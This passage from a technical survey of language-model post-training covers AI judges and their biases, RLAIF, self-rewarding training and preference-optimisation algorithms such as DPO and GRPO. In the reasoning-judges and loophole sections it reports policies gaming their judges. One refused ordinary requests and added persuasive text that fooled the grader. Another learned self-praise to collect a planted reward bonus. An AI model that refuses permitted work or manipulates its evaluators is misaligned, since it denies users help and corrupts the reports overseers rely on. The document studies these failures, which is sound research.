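| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

These models are long out of date. The position test was also deliberately hard, using answers that even people sometimes couldn't tell apart. Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't correct a judge's bias toward longer ones, because a padded answer is just as long in either position. High agreement with people doesn't rule out this bias either. If raters also prefer long answers, a judge that favors length will match their choices more often than one that ignores it.

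Self-preference is harder to measure. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bias was real. A proper test would need the same answer in two models' styles, and it is hard to change an answer's style without changing its quality.

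### Replacing human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with the verdicts of a model guided by about ten written principles, which they called a constitution. In the first of two stages, they took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts crowdworkers had written to provoke bad behaviour. The model wrote a response, criticised it under one of the principles and rewrote it, and could repeat this with other principles. In one example, it recommended an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then rewrote it as a refusal with a reason. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

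In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose between them according to one of the principles. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to those trained on human labels for harm. The older models were often evasive, because the people who labelled their training data had rewarded evasive responses. In the new comparison, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from a change in what the developers wanted, rather than from the model judging harm better than people did.

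The principles are also easier to review than tens of thousands of labels, because anyone can read ten sentences and object to one of them. But the principles don't determine how the judge will apply them. Two models given the same principle about harmful advice could rate the same answer to a question about fasting differently.

Bai and colleagues didn't directly compare human and AI labels for the same task. Lee and colleagues did, using a large PaLM 2 model to label data for a much smaller one. People evaluated the results:

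| Measure | Policy trained on human labels | Policy trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful response preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless responses (SFT model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people compared the two policies directly, neither had a statistically significant advantage in summaries or helpfulness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They tried only a few ways of combining the two kinds, and none improved on human labels alone.

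This is good evidence that AI labels can substitute for ordinary human labels, partly because people rather than another model judged the outcome. It doesn't show that the labels were right about things the evaluators couldn't check.

### Models that judge themselves

The judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy. When Lee and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model both as the judge and as the starting policy for helpful dialogue, people preferred the trained policy to the SFT model 66% of the time.

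In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of training in rounds. In each round, the latest model wrote responses, graded them itself and trained on the resulting preferences with DPO. They report that both its responses and its grading improved. After three rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored higher than Claude 2 and an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, though that benchmark also uses a language model as the judge.

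Wu and others proposed meta-rewarding in 2024. Gao and colleagues describe it as a further step in which the model assesses its own judgements and learns from those assessments to judge better. This could correct careless grading, but a model biased towards long answers may rate its own judgements more highly when they favour such answers.

A model can improve by learning from its own judgements if it recognises good responses more reliably than it writes them. In the running example, the old model writes C, the best response, only 20% of the time, but it might still choose C when asked to compare it with A. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler process in which the model makes no comparison, and a response's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. With this reward and β = 1, the best policy squares the old probabilities and rescales them. A, the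 worst response, rises from 50% to 66%, while C falls to 11%. This reward strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, so it helps only where the most likely responses are good.

### References and rubrics

A judge's verdict depends heavily on what the developer shows it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a maths problem that it could solve when asked separately. In a small test with the ordinary prompt, it failed in 14 of 20 trials. It failed in 6 when asked to solve the problem before grading, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was shown. It failed in only 3 when the researchers had it solve the problem without seeing the answers, then added its solution to the prompt as a reference. A judge tested in *JudgeBench* (2024) also writes its own reference answer before comparing responses.

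References also help when the judge provides a reward for training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on health questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors:

| What the judge used in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
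| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The difference between Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method and grading against a reference is only 0.3 points here, although they claim the rubric method is significantly better. Writing a rubric from a reference added about four points. The rubric has to suit the prompt, since a single generic rubric for every request did worse.

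GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, so the policy may partly have learned which answers that judge scores highly. A second experiment, on science questions, provides a better check. The policy trained with rubrics was up to 7% more accurate, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice test than one trained on the judge's unaided scores.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no rule can check the answer, but they are also useful for maths. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning even when the final answer is right.

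### Judges that reason first

In 2025, researchers trained judges such as DeepSeek-GRM and J1 to reason before giving a verdict. These judges did better on benchmarks, but Liu, Yu and colleagues point out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) that nobody had systematically tested whether using them in training also produced better policies.

They used the same design as the earlier study of over-optimisation, in which a strong model's scores count as true quality. Here the strong model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It graded responses from 0 to 9, and smaller judges learned to predict its grades. Some gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and had the strong model grade the results. In this table, agreement is a chance-corrected measure on which 100 is perfect:

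| Judge used in training | Agreement with the strong model | Did the strong model's grades for the policy hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with rubrics | 89.7 | No |
| 4 billion, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | No |
| 4 billion, first copied the strong model's reasoning | 85.9 | Yes |
| 8 billion, first copied the strong model's reasoning | 89.3 | Yes |

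Agreement on stored responses is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the strong model more closely than the smaller reasoning judge did. But every policy trained against judges without reasoning eventually got worse, even with a KL penalty.

The two apparent successes were also failures. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from a policy trained against the smaller reasoning judge and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text meant to convince the judge that refusing was correct. The strong model gave these responses high grades, even after the researchers had rewritten its instructions several times to add warnings about this tactic.

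GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, also overrated the policy. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A second, unrelated judge is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The result also confirms a worry about any experiment that treats a model's scores as the truth, since a graph of those scores would have shown steady improvement.

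### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) propose in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest exposure. Exposure is how often the policy writes a kind of bad answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. If the policy writes 256 responses per training step, a kind of bad answer that it writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. Another kind that it writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns only about one, although the judge is worse at spotting it.

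They tested this with judges that compared maths answers with a reference. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. This was also the flaw that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. On hard problems, the policy exploited a more accurate judge in all three runs, and the less accurate model that judge was built from in one of three.

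All the exploitation happened on hard problems. When a policy rarely finds the right answer, a bad answer that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one kind of bad answer with a rule, and each time the policy produced another kind that the judge accepted.

These results don't show how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. Lyu and colleagues had taught the policy to write the bad answers occasionally, because it almost never did so by itself. In three runs without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

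Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also created the flaw on purpose, by adding a bonus to a rubric judge's score when a response contained a feature such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. It tended to do so sooner when the feature was already more common in good responses than in bad ones, because training then reinforced the feature and response quality together.

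In one of these runs, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But the self-praising policy scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, with 10.5 against 8.5.

### Whose preferences the judge passes on

One objection to AI feedback is that it teaches a model only other models' habits. The clearest case is preference leakage, which Li and others named in 2025. It occurs when the judge is related to the model that generated the training data, for example when they are the same model or belong to the same family. Suppose a developer trains a small model on GPT-4o's responses and then uses GPT-4o to grade it. The small model may get a high grade for phrasing it copied from GPT-4o. This can happen even when the test includes none of GPT-4o's own responses.

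*NormasTCU* also gives the objection some support. Language models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.63 to 0.91, well above their agreement with people, though the 0.91 comes from one model answering under two different prompts.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) used a majority vote of three models to check responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. Individually, the models had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus. If their mistakes were independent and the labels evenly split, the majority vote would have a kappa of about 0.85. Its actual kappa was 0.74, which suggests that the models often made the same mistakes.

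A defender of AI feedback can reply that a judge's habits come largely from people. Zheng and colleagues argue this, noting that strong models have usually been through RLHF. Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 models as both judge and policy, yet people liked the resulting policy as much as one trained on human labels. The reply is most convincing for judging whether a summary is clear or a response is polite, because the model has seen plenty of human opinion on such questions. It is less convincing for a new dispute or a community that wrote little of the training text. A judge can also add biases that people don't have, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

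Developers can also use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, cites work showing that this can recover human preferences under certain conditions. In a simple version, suppose the judge picks the longer response in 62% of 10,000 pairs. People label 500 of the same pairs and pick the longer response in 50%, while the judge picks it in 61% of those 500. Subtracting that 11-point difference from 62% gives an estimate that people would pick the longer response in 51% of all 10,000 pairs. The correction holds only for responses like those that people labelled, so a developer who keeps training the policy needs new human labels as its responses change.

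## Algorithms that turn feedback into an update

The algorithm takes a policy, responses and feedback on them, and computes a gradient coefficient for every token. This coefficient determines how strongly training raises or lowers the token's probability. Gao and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they need one response, two or a longer list to compute it.

### One response at a time

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) has the simplest coefficient, 1 for a response that passes a check and 0 for any other.

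PPO's coefficient is the advantage, which is roughly a response's reward minus the reward that the critic predicted. The reward includes the KL penalty. In Shao and colleagues' description, the reward model usually scores only the last token, while β log(π / π_ref) is subtracted from the reward at every token, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give that token. The penalty therefore lowers the reward for tokens that are more likely under the policy than under the reference policy, and raises it for tokens that are less likely.

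In the running example, A, B and C are single tokens with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the old model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so there is no penalty, and a good critic predicts the average reward of 0.7. The coefficients are then −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C. Suppose β = 1 and training has reached the best policy, with probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. C's reward minus its penalty is 2 − log(0.529/0.2), or about 1.03. The same calculation gives 1.03 for A and B, so the critic predicts 1.03, every coefficient is zero and the policy doesn't change.

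PPO also limits how far the policy moves on a single batch of responses. Developers often make several updates from the same batch, and after the first one the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and a its advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

min( ρa, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × a )

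where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) means ρ held within those two limits. With ε = 0.2, C's coefficient drops to zero once its probability rises above 0.24, and A's drops to zero once its probability falls below 0.40. If an update moves C's probability the wrong way, say down to 0.15, the minimum picks the unclipped term and the coefficient still pushes it back up. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference policy over the whole of training, whereas clipping restrains each step. If the developer makes only one update per batch, ρ is always 1 and clipping does nothing.

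KTO, from Ethayarajh and others, needs only a label that marks a single response as good or bad, such as a thumbs-up. Its full name, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, refers to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as the average of w(1 − v), where w is a weight and v is the response's value, between 0 and 1. For a good response v is σ(u), and for a bad one it is σ(−u), with

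u = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − z

The reference point z is β times an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Differentiating gives a coefficient of wβ σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), positive for good responses and negative for bad ones. It is 0.25wβ when u is 0 and about 0.10wβ when u is 2 or −2. KTO therefore makes small updates for responses that the policy already handles well and for those it handles very badly. The small updates for badly handled responses help if the label was wrong, but not if the response was just hard to learn.

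According to Gao and colleagues, KTO matches or beats DPO and copes well when one kind of label is much rarer than the other.

### Deriving DPO from the best policy

DPO starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). RLHF learns the reward first and then searches for this policy. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that a policy determines a reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

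r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the β log Z(x) term cancels. Write y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one, and h for the gap between their log-ratios:

h = log [ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − log [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]

The probability that a rater picks y_w is then σ(βh), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

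DPO loss = −log σ(βh)

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation. Gao and colleagues' survey omits the first logarithm from the rearranged formula, but the loss just below it is correct.

The example confirms that h needs the logarithm. At β = 1, the best policy raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.529 and lowers that of A from 0.5 to 0.179. The log-ratios are about 0.97 and −1.03, so h is 2, exactly the difference between their rewards. Each log-ratio is about 1.03 below the true reward, and this gap is log Z, which cancels when we subtract. Without the logarithm, the difference would be about 2.29 instead of 2.

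The derivation treats the policy as its own reward model, so DPO's coefficient resembles the push in reward-model training. It is β × (1 − σ(βh)) for the chosen response and the same number with a minus sign for the rejected one. At the start of training h is 0 and the coefficient is β × 0.5. Once βh reaches 2, it is β × 0.12, because the policy already predicts the rater's choice with 88% confidence. If the policy has the pair badly wrong, with βh at −2, it is β × 0.88. (These coefficients apply to the sum over a response's tokens. Shao and colleagues write a version that averages over tokens, and they leave β out of the coefficient.)

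With β = 0.1, βh reaches 2 only when h is 20, which means the chosen response has become almost 500 million times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was before. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one's probability stays the same, this takes an increase of only 0.1 in the chosen response's average log-probability per token.

SLiC-HF, an older pairwise method, uses a coarser coefficient. Ignoring its extra SFT term, the coefficient is 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one until the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a fixed margin, and 0 for both after that.

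### Certain labels, IPO and SimPO

Like a reward model's loss, DPO's average loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two responses' rewards when raters disagree, but when they all pick the same response, widening the gap always lowers the loss slightly. The policy can then approach the minimum only by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer affects where training ends up. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so nearly every label looks unanimous.

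Azar and others identified this problem, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports their explanation that removing the reward model also removes a restraint on the policy. A reward model trained on the same certain label usually learns a finite difference in reward, which the KL penalty can counterbalance. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this limit. In practice, the shrinking coefficient slows the policy's change, and developers stop training long before any probability reaches zero. The danger is therefore greatest when they go through a small dataset many times.

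Azar and others' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), aims at the penalised win rate instead of the penalised reward. Its loss is

IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

where τ is the weight of the KL penalty. Instead of rewarding ever wider gaps, IPO sets a target. Its coefficient is 1/τ − 2h, so with τ = 0.1 it starts at 10, falls to zero when h reaches 5, and turns negative beyond that, pulling the two responses back together. This table gives the gap h with the lowest average loss for each algorithm, when many raters have judged the same pair:

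| Raters who pick the first response | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 73% | 9.9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

The two columns use different scales because β and τ don't mean quite the same thing. In the DPO column, the gap more than quadruples as agreement rises from 73% to 99%, and it becomes infinite at 100%. In the IPO column, the gap barely grows between 99% and 100%.

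*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that, because IPO's target is fixed, it can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. With τ = 0.1, reaching zero loss raises the chosen response's log-probability by 5 relative to the rejected one's. If the reference policy favoured the rejected response by 8, the trained policy still favours it by 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely. A developer who asked for closeness to the reference policy should arguably get this result. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a more awkward point, which also applies to DPO. Both losses depend only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so they don't control how far either response's probability moves.

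SimPO removes the reference policy altogether, which saves the memory needed to hold it. It replaces each log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token and asks for a margin γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ( β × [ average log π(y_w) − average log π(y_l) ] − γ )

Averaging log-probability over tokens keeps a long response from scoring low just because it has more tokens. Suppose a chosen response has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The sums are −200 and −60, so summing would rank the rejected response far higher, while averaging ranks the chosen one slightly higher. DPO instead handles length by comparing each response's probability with its probability under the reference policy.

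In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the original DPO consistently beat two variants without a reference policy, though neither variant was SimPO. A good reference policy also carries information. A response can have a low probability because it is bad or because it uses rare words, and comparing its probability with the one under the reference policy cancels out much of the effect of rare words.

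### Groups of responses

GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the coefficient for every token in that response, apart from a small adjustment for the KL penalty. If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the coefficients before that adjustment are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Shao and colleagues put the penalty directly into the loss, where it adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to each token's coefficient. With their β of 0.04, the penalty lowers the coefficient by 0.02 for a token that is twice as likely as under the reference policy.

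DeepSeekMath also tried scoring each step of a solution with a process reward model. In this version, a token's coefficient is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a wrong step lowers the coefficients of its own tokens and of those before it.

Dividing by the standard deviation looks like housekeeping, but it changes which problems the model learns most from. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out for rewards of 0 and 1. If k of G responses are correct, GRPO's update for the prompt is

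update = ( √(k(G − k)) / G ) × ( average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the wrong ones )

The number in front is the standard deviation itself. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, has the square of that number in front instead. For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | GRPO coefficients (correct, wrong) | Number in front, GRPO | Number in front, Dr. GRPO |
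|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1, −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under GRPO, a problem with one correct answer in eight gets about two thirds of the weight of a problem with four, while under Dr. GRPO it gets less than half. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards raises the share of the learning signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong, and would therefore provide no learning signal. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples more prompts to replace them.

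They describe the standard deviation as exactly the size of the update, which is true in their simplified model. For language models in general, the size also depends on the length of the difference between the two average gradients, which varies from prompt to prompt. Their formula also covers only the first update on each batch and leaves out the KL penalty. Their training run used 6,000 simulated problems, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show which variant trains better language models.

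Some methods learn from a ranking instead of rewards. RRHF breaks the ranking into pairs, while Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) treats it as a series of choices, in which the policy should favour the best response over all the others, then the second best over the rest, and so on.

### Algorithms that fit two classes

ReMax, a relative of PPO that needs less computation, is hard to place in Gao and colleagues' classification. It has no critic and instead subtracts the reward of a second response, which the program produces by always taking the most probable token. In the running example, the old model's most probable response is A, with a reward of 0, so at first the coefficients are 0, 1 and 2. Computing each coefficient takes two responses, yet the survey describes ReMax among the methods that need one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ReMax should count as pairwise, and they explain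 the problem in an appendix. ReMax and GRPO need other responses to compute a response's coefficient, but then they train on each response separately, whereas DPO's loss can't be split up in this way. GRPO therefore belongs with the listwise methods if we sort by how many responses the coefficient requires, but with PPO if we sort by whether the loss can be split up by response.

KTO has a similar problem that the survey doesn't discuss. It needs a label for only one response, but its reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence, which in practice comes from other responses in the batch. Even RFT can change class. One version, RAFT, uses a reward model to rank a set of responses and keeps the best, so whether a response gets a 1 or a 0 depends on the others. Conversely, the survey counts Chain-of-Hindsight as pairwise, but its training is ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed coefficient,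 on text that contains a good and a bad response with a description of each.

Most of these algorithms compare a response with something else, and that choice is more informative than the algorithm's class. PPO uses a critic's prediction, ReMax the most probable response, GRPO the group average, and DPO the other response in the pair. GRPO and DPO are therefore more similar than their classes suggest. If a GRPO group has only two responses, one right and one wrong, their coefficients are +1 and −1, as they would be in DPO if its updates didn't shrink as the model learned to favor the right response.

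A developer choosing an algorithm needs to know what kind of feedback it requires, which the survey's classes only partly show. KTO can use a file of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while DPO needs preference pairs. ReMax and GRPO need a way to score new responses, which a file of old ratings can't provide.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

During DPO training, the chosen response often loses probability along with the rejected one. Razin and others named this likelihood displacement in 2024. The loss allows it because it depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. If the chosen response's log-ratio falls to −10 and the rejected one's falls to −30, the gap is 20, the same as if they had moved to +10 and −10.

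In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect after training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell on test prompts too, so memorisation of the training pairs isn't the only cause. They attribute the drop to the similarity of the two responses in many pairs. In one UltraFeedback pair, both responses are "Female." In another, the chosen response is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one differs only in leaving out three words.

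A little geometry shows why similarity matters. Let g_w be the change in the model's parameters that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and g_l the same for the rejected one. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l. For a small step on a single pair, the chosen response's log-probability therefore changes in proportion to

g_w · g_w − g_w · g_l

If the two responses use the parameters in unrelated ways, g_w · g_l is near zero and the chosen response's log-probability rises. If they are similar, lowering the rejected response's log-probability also lowers the chosen one's. For example, with only two parameters, g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (1.5, 1), the chosen response's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the rejected one's by 1.5 − 3.25 = −1.75. Both fall, but the loss still improves because the gap between them widens by 1.25.

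Yang and colleagues found that g_w · g_l was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs. This confirms that the drag is common, but not that it usually outweighs the gain, which requires g_w · g_l to be larger than g_w · g_w. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a helpful effect of the same mechanism. In its single-pair test, a training step raised the probability of the chosen response and of another response similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly affected that of an unrelated one.

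The pair doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) credits Razin and others with showing that, when each response is a single token, DPO can shift probability to undesirable responses. For instance, if someone asks whether to mix bleach and ammonia, and a rater prefers "Don't" to "Never", training the model to separate these two similar answers could lower the probability of both and make "Sure" more likely.

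A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault, though. In the running example, the best policy at β = 1 lowers B from 0.300 to 0.292, even though raters prefer B to A. A developer who trained on that pair and watched only B would see displacement, but the probability has gone to C, which is better than both. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) hypothesizes more broadly that chosen responses often start out among the reference policy's most likely ones, and that learning a complex skill such as following instructions lowers their probability by spreading it over more responses. To check whether a fall is harmful, a developer can sample responses from the trained policy and see which have become more common.

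Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Razin and others proposed filtering the dataset, while DPO-positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy.
- ORPO and CPO combine a pairwise loss with an SFT loss on the chosen response, which directly raises its probability.
- DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number f between 0 and 1, which weakens the downward push.

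In the two-parameter example, setting f to 0.6 changes the chosen response by 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 instead of −0.5, but the gap widens by only 0.55 instead of 1.25. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off arises whenever the gradients have the signs they usually found, and they recommend keeping f close to 1. Their models also beat DPO in a win-rate test, but they designed that test to bring out the advantage of raising the chosen response's probability.

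### How much the loss matters

Papers that propose new losses usually report that they beat DPO, but those papers use different models and data. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, implemented 51 algorithms in one program and trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. The largest test compared DPO with 19 of its variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points.

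That isn't quite proof that the variants are equivalent. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO on average and missed the strict threshold, which five runs can reach only if the difference is large and steady. Results for the main algorithms also changed a great deal with the size of the model:

| Algorithm | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
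| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO goes from last to first. Li estimates that the choice of loss is worth about one point, but the four preference losses differ by more than five points at the larger size. The results at that size are uncertain because a software bug had made repeated runs identical, and Li reran only smaller models after fixing it. Li also trained only a small set of added parameters in the 7-billion-parameter models, though a check at 3 billion parameters suggests that this made little difference. Formatting explains part of the ranking, since SimPO's larger model wrote its answers in the form that the marking program expected, while SFT lost 3.9 points for answers in other forms.

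SimPO's settings may not have suited it either. Li lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so the average log-probability per token has to differ by 5 before SimPO reaches its margin. A typical chosen token would then be about 150 times as likely as a typical rejected one. A gap that large is unlikely, so SimPO's coefficient would have stayed near 0.62β throughout training instead of shrinking as the policy learned. Using the same settings for every loss simplifies a comparison, but it can favour the loss they were chosen for.

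The differences almost disappeared outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, five of the algorithms scored within 0.54 points of one another on the harder MATH problems and within 0.47 points on three tests of general reasoning. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because Li trained only on maths with checkable answers. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) compared algorithms on a different task, writing product reviews in the style of particular Amazon users. IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO didn't consistently beat DPO, and some did noticeably worse. This preliminary test measured overlap with the users' real reviews, not whether anyone preferred the results.

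DPO is a sensible default among losses that learn from the same stored pairs, and a developer who wants to switch should test the alternative at the model size they plan to use. The content of the pairs probably deserves more attention than the choice of loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are mediocre, replacing DPO with IPO mostly changes how strongly the policy learns to favour them.

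## On-policy, off-policy, online and offline

The same algorithm can train on responses from many sources, with feedback collected before or during training. Responses are on-policy if the current policy wrote them and off-policy if anything else did, including an earlier version of the policy. Feedback is online if it arrives during training and offline if it was collected beforehand. These are separate distinctions, though many papers use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably.

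### The four combinations

| | Online feedback | Offline feedback |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy responses | DPO with a live judge; the first update that PPO or GRPO makes from each batch | Only the first update of training |
| Off-policy responses | PPO's later updates from the same batch | DPO on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback; RFT on answers that the SFT model wrote beforehand |

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) introduced a version of DPO that collects preferences during training. At each step, the current policy generates two responses and a language model picks the better one. Winata and colleagues note that the update can use the loss from DPO, IPO or SLiC.

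Stored feedback covers only responses generated before training began, so it is closest to on-policy when the starting model generated them. Those responses are on-policy for the first update but off-policy afterwards, because that update changes the model. Gao and colleagues state this rule explicitly.

They also say that live feedback on off-policy responses is rare. Under their own rule it is common, because after the first update on each batch, PPO's remaining updates use responses from an earlier version of the policy.

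### Hard cases

The policy's responses can become very unlike the starting model's. The *Alignment Guidebook* (Guo and Xiong, 2024) reports that RLHF often takes the policy to a KL divergence of more than 20 from the starting model. KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so at least one response must have a log-ratio that high. The policy is at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to produce that response as the starting model is, so a dataset written by the starting model would almost certainly not contain it.

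DPO in rounds is harder to classify. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, a judge labels them, and the program minimises the DPO loss on the whole batch before the next round begins. If a round takes 50 updates, only the first uses strictly on-policy responses. Feedback arrives during training, but each round's labels are all collected before that round's updates. Guo and Xiong call this "on-policy and iterative online", which is reasonable if we count rounds instead of updates.

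Responses written by a stronger model are off-policy, however good they are, but responses written by the policy remain on-policy even if a stronger model judges them. Zhao and colleagues apply this distinction to distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. Distillation is off-policy if the teacher wrote the text, and on-policy if the student wrote it and the teacher only supplied the targets.

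Suppose a rater corrects the policy's own summary by changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday". The original is on-policy, but the edited version is off-policy under the strict rule because a person chose one of its words. If the policy gave "Thursday" a probability of 0.6 and "Tuesday" 0.1, and the change doesn't affect the probabilities of the later words, the edited summary is a sixth as likely as the original, so the policy could easily have written it. A summary by a different model is also off-policy under this rule, though it might be millions of times less likely.

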